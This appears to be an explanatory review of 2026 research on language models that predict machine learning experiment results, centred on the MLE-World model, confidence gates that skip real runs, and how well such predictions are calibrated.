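Running a small experiment can add to the evidence from reading the code. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that only reads candidate programs with one that also runs small pilot experiments. The model that only reads raised an agent's average score on a set of research tasks from 0.684 to 0.711, and the one that also runs pilots raised it to 0.729. With either model, the agent matched its unaided 24-hour result in about 15 hours.

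### Predicting how much a change will help

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models predict the new score rather than choose between two programs, because a choice doesn't show how large a difference the model predicts.

The researchers started from a working program for each of eight MLE-Bench tasks. A model proposed four changes, implemented each one, and then proposed two further changes to each of the four results. Three models did this for every task, producing 288 ideas, 269 of them usable. To get a good spread of outcomes, the researchers asked for ideas that would improve the score in half of the cases and plausible ideas that would worsen it in the other half.

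Five models then predicted the score after each change. Each model received the task, the current program and its score, the idea, and the exact edits to the code. To compare score changes across tasks, the researchers divided each change by the standard deviation of the changes on that task.

| Model | Variation explained (R²) | Slope | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
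| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

R² is 1 if the predictions and the real changes fall exactly on a straight line, and 0 if they are unrelated. If the changes follow a bell curve, the idea a model ranks first beats the average idea by, on average, √R² times as much as the best idea does. For Claude Opus 5.5, √R² is 70%.

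The slope is how much the prediction rises when the real change rises by one unit. All the slopes are below 1, and Bansal and colleagues correctly conclude that the models underestimate large changes. A sensible forecaster who was unsure of the results would also do this. If each idea is equally likely to gain 2 units or nothing, and nobody can tell which, the best prediction for every idea is 1, which is too low for the ideas that work and too high for those that fail.

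Someone choosing an experiment needs to know the reverse relation, which is how much the score actually changes, on average, for each unit of change the model predicts. In a linear fit, this is R² divided by the slope, or 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80 for Claude Opus 5.5, and it is between 0.6 and 0.75 for the other models. By this measure, the models somewhat overestimate the changes.

The accuracy figures for direction are also hard to apply to ordinary use, where every idea is meant to help. When the researchers asked Claude Fable 5.1 for improvements, 88% of its ideas improved the score. Predicting success every time would therefore have been right for 88% of those ideas, a higher accuracy than any model achieved on the mixed set.

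Claude Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 for the task of recognising toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. In the dog-breed task, GPT-6 Astra proposed a change that it expected to do harm, a tenfold increase in a penalty that keeps a model's weights small. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted that this would worsen the result by 1.29 units, but it improved the result by 1.00.

More reasoning helped the three strongest models, raising Claude Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 at the lowest setting to 0.49 at the highest. But the researchers ran each idea only once, so they don't know how much of the remaining error comes from random variation in training, which no model could predict. *TasteVal* (2026) estimates this unpredictable error for a different set of experiments. Its simple baseline predicts that the next score will equal the last one, and models have closed about half of the gap between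 that baseline's error and the unpredictable error.

Records of earlier experiments can improve a model's predictions more than extra reasoning does. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, gave models the results of previous experiments on the same system and asked them to rank new ones. They measured the agreement between the predicted and real rankings on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The records raised the average agreement across five systems from 0.51 to 0.77. On one of those systems, increasing the reasoning effort from low to maximum raised agreement from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at low effort raised it to 0.89.

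### MLE-World, a small model trained on logged runs

In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the model itself on such records. They used Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, and 497,056 logged runs of programs that AIDE had written for 17 MLE-Bench tasks. More than half of those programs had crashed, and another 7% had run out of time.

MLE-World reads the program, a list of the installed software with version numbers, a summary of the data and the time limit. It then predicts four things in a fixed order:

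1. The type of exception, or none if the program finishes normally. There are 82 possible labels, including the one for no exception.
2. The terminal output, meaning everything that the program would print, such as training logs or an error message.
3. The validation score.
4. Whether the program writes a file of answers to submit.

Ko and colleagues tested it on 1,700 other programs for the same 17 tasks. Two programs rarely print exactly the same text, so another language model judged whether the predicted output matched the real one. If the program crashed, both outputs had to point to the same repair. If it ran successfully, their main scores could differ by up to 15%. The judge agreed with human labels in 96.7% of 120 test cases.

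| Method | Terminal output | Exception type | Validation score within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-World | 77.9% | 86.4% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.1% | 57.2% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 17.8% | 27.5% | 16.3% |
| Copying the record of the most similar training program | 28.0% | 41.1% | 55.6% |

MLE-World did far better than much larger models. Its typical answer was 160 tokens long, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reasoned at length and used about 12,000.

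The larger models had no records from these tasks, which explains much of the difference in validation scores. Copying the score of a similar program was right 55.6% of the time, three times as often as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Copying works much less well for crashes, because changing one line can cause a different error. Copying gave the right cause of a crash in 14.0% of cases, compared with 76.4% for MLE-World, so the small model had learned more than the usual results for each task.

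MLE-World's advantage over DeepSeek-V4-Flash shrank on unfamiliar tasks. On 300 programs from three tasks left out of training, MLE-World's predicted terminal output matched the real output 53.3% of the time, against 42.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was slightly better at predicting the type of exception, at 63.7% against 60.3%, but that difference is within the margin of error.

### Which outcomes are hard to predict

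MLE-World identified all 161 programs that failed with a SyntaxError, which occurs when code breaks Python's grammar. In 90.1% of those cases, its predicted output also pointed to the right mistake. It identified 98.3% of NameErrors, which occur when a program uses a name it never defined, but only half of the 26 IndexErrors, which often depend on the size of the data.

MLE-World was least accurate on timeouts. It predicted the right type of outcome for 61.7% of the 81 programs that timed out or were interrupted, and the right terminal output for 46.1%. To recognise a timeout, a model has to estimate the running time from the size of the network, the amount of data and the number of passes through it. In the logs, the same program sometimes finished in one run and timed out in another, so some cases have no fixed answer.

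When a model fails to predict a timeout, the program uses its whole time limit and returns no score. In a set of eight-hour trials, only 2.8% of AIDE's real runs timed out, but they took up half of its execution time.

According to its published accuracies, MLE-World predicted the wrong type for 16.3% of crashing programs. Some of those errors confused one exception with another, so it made the false acceptance of predicting a normal finish for at most 16.3% of these programs. The limit for programs that timed out is 38.3%.

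### How the confidence gate works

A *confidence gate* runs a program for real only when the model's confidence in its prediction is low. MLE-World's confidence comes from the first thing it predicts, the exception type. Each of the 82 labels is a single token, so the model assigns a probability to every label before it writes anything else. The confidence is the largest of these probabilities:

p_max = max over all labels c of p(c | program and its context).

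Suppose the model gives "no exception" a probability of 0.72, ValueError 0.18 and all the other labels together 0.10. It predicts with a confidence of 0.72 that the program will finish normally.

The agent writes four candidate programs at each step, MLE-World predicts their results, and a selection rule produces one program. The gate then works as follows:

1. If MLE-World predicts a timeout, the agent doesn't run the program.
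2. If the predicted validation score would be a new best, the agent runs the program whatever the confidence.
3. In all other cases, the gate compares the confidence with a threshold. There is one threshold for predicted successes and another for predicted failures.
4. If the confidence is below the threshold or missing, the agent runs the program and uses the real output.
5. If the confidence is high enough, the agent treats the predicted output as if it were real and uses it to write the next version.

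At the end, the agent submits the program with the best validation score from a real run, so it never submits an untested program. A wrong prediction can still waste time, misdirect the search or make the agent lose a good program.

Under the first rule, if MLE-World wrongly predicts that a good but slow program will time out, the program is never run, so there is no real result to expose the false rejection.

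There are two thresholds because the two kinds of run differ in cost. Half of the programs that MLE-World expected to fail took 3 seconds or less, so running them is cheap, and the real error message helps with the repair. For predicted successes the median was 115 seconds, and some took far longer. Ko and colleagues used the 1,700 test programs to estimate what different thresholds would do:

| Predicted result | Threshold | Wrong predictions among skipped runs | Running time saved |
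|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.90 | 15.5% | 67.7% |
| Success | 0.50 | 17.8% | 99.6% |
| Failure | 0.83 | 15.0% | 55.9% |
| Failure | 0.56 | 19.9% | 87.7% |

A prediction that an experiment will succeed counts as wrong here if the predicted validation score is off by more than 5%, and a prediction of failure counts as wrong if it gives the wrong exception or cause.

After short trials, the researchers set the threshold for successes at 0.50 in every experiment. At that level the gate accepts almost every predicted success, so confidence has little effect on the longest runs. Most of the real runs of promising programs must come from the second rule, which always checks a new best score.

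### What the gate saved and what the search gained

Ko and colleagues combined MLE-World with five selection rules:

- Best-of-N picks the program with the best predicted validation score, a form of best-of-k selection.
- Sequential revises one program three times, using the predicted output each time, and then picks the best version.
- Pairwise has a language model compare the programs two at a time, along with their predicted outputs.
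- Fusion has a language model combine the four programs into a new one.
- UCB, short for upper confidence bound, adds a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted score.

UCB adds a bonus for uncertainty so that it can still pick a program that MLE-World may have underestimated. It divides the predicted improvement by the absolute value of the current best score, then adds half of the uncertainty, 1 − p_max. Suppose the current best accuracy is 0.80. A program with a predicted accuracy of 0.84 and a confidence (p_max) of 0.95 scores 0.04/0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075. One with a predicted accuracy of 0.83 and a confidence of 0.80 scores 0.03/0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.138, so UCB picks the second.

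Each rule had three 12-hour trials on each of the 17 tasks. The results are percentiles, the share of human leaderboard entries that the agent's submission beat. AIDE without MLE-World averaged 45.4. The table gives changes in percentile points, each with its standard error, a measure of how much the figure would vary by chance.

| Selection rule | Gain over AIDE, no gate | Further change with the gate | Real execution time saved by the gate |
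|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | +5.9 ± 4.1 | +4.1 ± 6.4 | 31.5% |
| Pairwise | +1.7 ± 2.5 | +1.2 ± 4.1 | 34.5% |
| Fusion | +2.1 ± 3.1 | +4.7 ± 1.3 | 39.8% |
| Best-of-N | +4.8 ± 3.3 | +2.7 ± 2.1 | 32.6% |
| UCB | +6.7 ± 2.5 | −0.9 ± 2.4 | 30.0% |

Every rule saves 30% to 40% of the time, but the gains in quality are much less certain. A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be chance, and without the gate only UCB's gain is larger than that. Even UCB's gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers tuned the size of its bonus on the same 17 tasks. With the gate, only Fusion's further gain is larger than about two standard errors.

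All five gains over AIDE are positive, but they are not independent evidence, because each compares a rule with the same AIDE trials. If AIDE was unlucky in those trials, every rule would look better. The paper's headline gain of 22.1% is the increase from AIDE's 45.4 to 55.4 for Sequential with the gate. Sequential has the largest standard errors in the table.

AIDE had another disadvantage, since MLE-World had learned from about half a million earlier runs on these tasks, which AIDE could not access. The researchers did not test how well AIDE would do if it could look them up.

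In a more controlled experiment, Ko and colleagues took 153 points from recorded searches, wrote four programs at each, and ran them all. Choosing one of the four at random gave an average percentile of 10.9. Choosing at random among those that MLE-World predicted would work raised this to 16.4, a gain of 5.5 ± 1.2. Picking the one with the best predicted score added only 0.7 ± 0.8. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding broken programs, and little from predicting which working program would score best.

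### Comparison with random skipping

A gate could save time by skipping runs even if it chose which ones to skip no better than chance. Ko and colleagues therefore compared the confidence gate with one that ran a program with 50% probability whenever the other rules didn't decide. They tested both gates using Best-of-N for eight hours.

The confidence gate used 4.49 hours of real execution per trial, 19% less than the random gate's 5.54. The final percentiles were almost the same, at 47.2 and 47.4.

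The researchers conclude that the savings depend on which runs the gate skips as well as on how many. The experiment can't separate these two effects, because the two gates did not skip equally often. At a threshold of 0.50, the confidence gate skips nearly all the runs predicted to succeed, while the random gate still executes half of them, including some of the longest. A random gate that skipped more runs might have saved as much.

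Both gates, including the random one, scored higher than best-of-N with no gate, which had reached 39.5 in an earlier set of eight-hour trials. Those trials used different random seeds, but the comparison suggests that saving time by skipping runs may matter more than choosing the right runs to skip.

Even with the confidence gate, timeouts took up between 34% and 42% of the remaining real execution time across the five rules in the eight-hour trials.

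### What calibration means for a gate

A model's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) explains that calibration is useful for predictions about code because a confidence threshold then corresponds to a known level of reliability.

A gate also needs correct predictions to receive higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that is right 78% of the time and always reports 78% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its correct predictions from its wrong ones. A model whose confidence is always 15 points too high can still work well in a gate, as long as someone measures the real error rate at each threshold. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *When to Answer and When to Defer*, point out that common methods for correcting the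 confidence of code models often improve calibration without improving how well confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones.

MLE-World's confidence helps identify which of its predictions are more likely to be correct. When Ko and colleagues sorted the 1,700 test programs into five groups by confidence, the share of exception types, terminal outputs and validation scores it predicted correctly rose from the lowest group to the highest.

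MLE-World's confidence is a poor guide to the exact chance of error because it only concerns the type of exception. It can be very high for a program that is expected to finish, even when the program's score is uncertain. Among predicted successes with a confidence of at least 0.90, 15.5% of the predicted validation scores were more than 5% off. The researchers avoided this problem by choosing thresholds from measured errors instead of taking the probabilities at face value.

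Zheng and colleagues used a different measure of confidence, a number the model states with its choice. Averaged over many tasks, choices with higher stated confidence were right more often, but this average can hide large errors on single tasks. Picking one of two programs implies at least 50% confidence, so DeepSeek-V3.2 must have been overconfident on the forest task, where it was right 38.7% of the time.

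### Why confidence may not carry over

The thresholds for MLE-World come from new programs for familiar tasks. On the three tasks left out of training, the model's accuracy on exception types fell from 86.4% to 60.3%. If its confidence fell by a similar amount, a gate would still be safe because it would run more programs. If its confidence stayed high, the gate would accept many more wrong predictions. Either outcome is possible, since Ko and colleagues did not test the gate on new tasks.

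The search can also make predictions less reliable. The test programs were a sample from past runs, but Best-of-N picks the program with the highest predicted score, which favours programs whose scores MLE-World has overestimated. Always running a predicted new best for real catches many of these cases. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) has no such check when predicted scores replace real ones as the reward for training an agent, although the paper warns that the two can differ.

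Results from similar systems can lead to wrong predictions. Wang and colleagues describe a change to Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training. Similar changes had mostly helped on other systems, so a simple predictor that averaged the most similar records forecast an improvement. The new system already used Muon, and the change made it worse. A language model given no records predicted the loss almost exactly.

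Ji and Ding (2026), in *Rehearse*, found the same kind of problem within a single project. They took logs from an agent that improves a machine learning program by repeatedly trying changes and keeping those that work. Three language models judged which of two proposed changes would help more. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and its verdict counted only if it chose the same change both times, which is a simple measure of confidence.

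The verdicts were right 82.8% of the time before the agent had made any successful changes, but only 56.9% of the time after three or more successes. Even so, the judges gave a verdict on 85% of the later pairs, up from 76% of the early ones. Late changes may be harder to judge because the gains are smaller by then, but with a good measure of confidence, the judges would have given fewer verdicts on them.

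Ji and Ding then showed the judges a short list of similar changes that the agent had already tried in the same project, with the real result of each. Accuracy on the late pairs rose to 83.5%, and the share of pairs that received a verdict fell to 77%.
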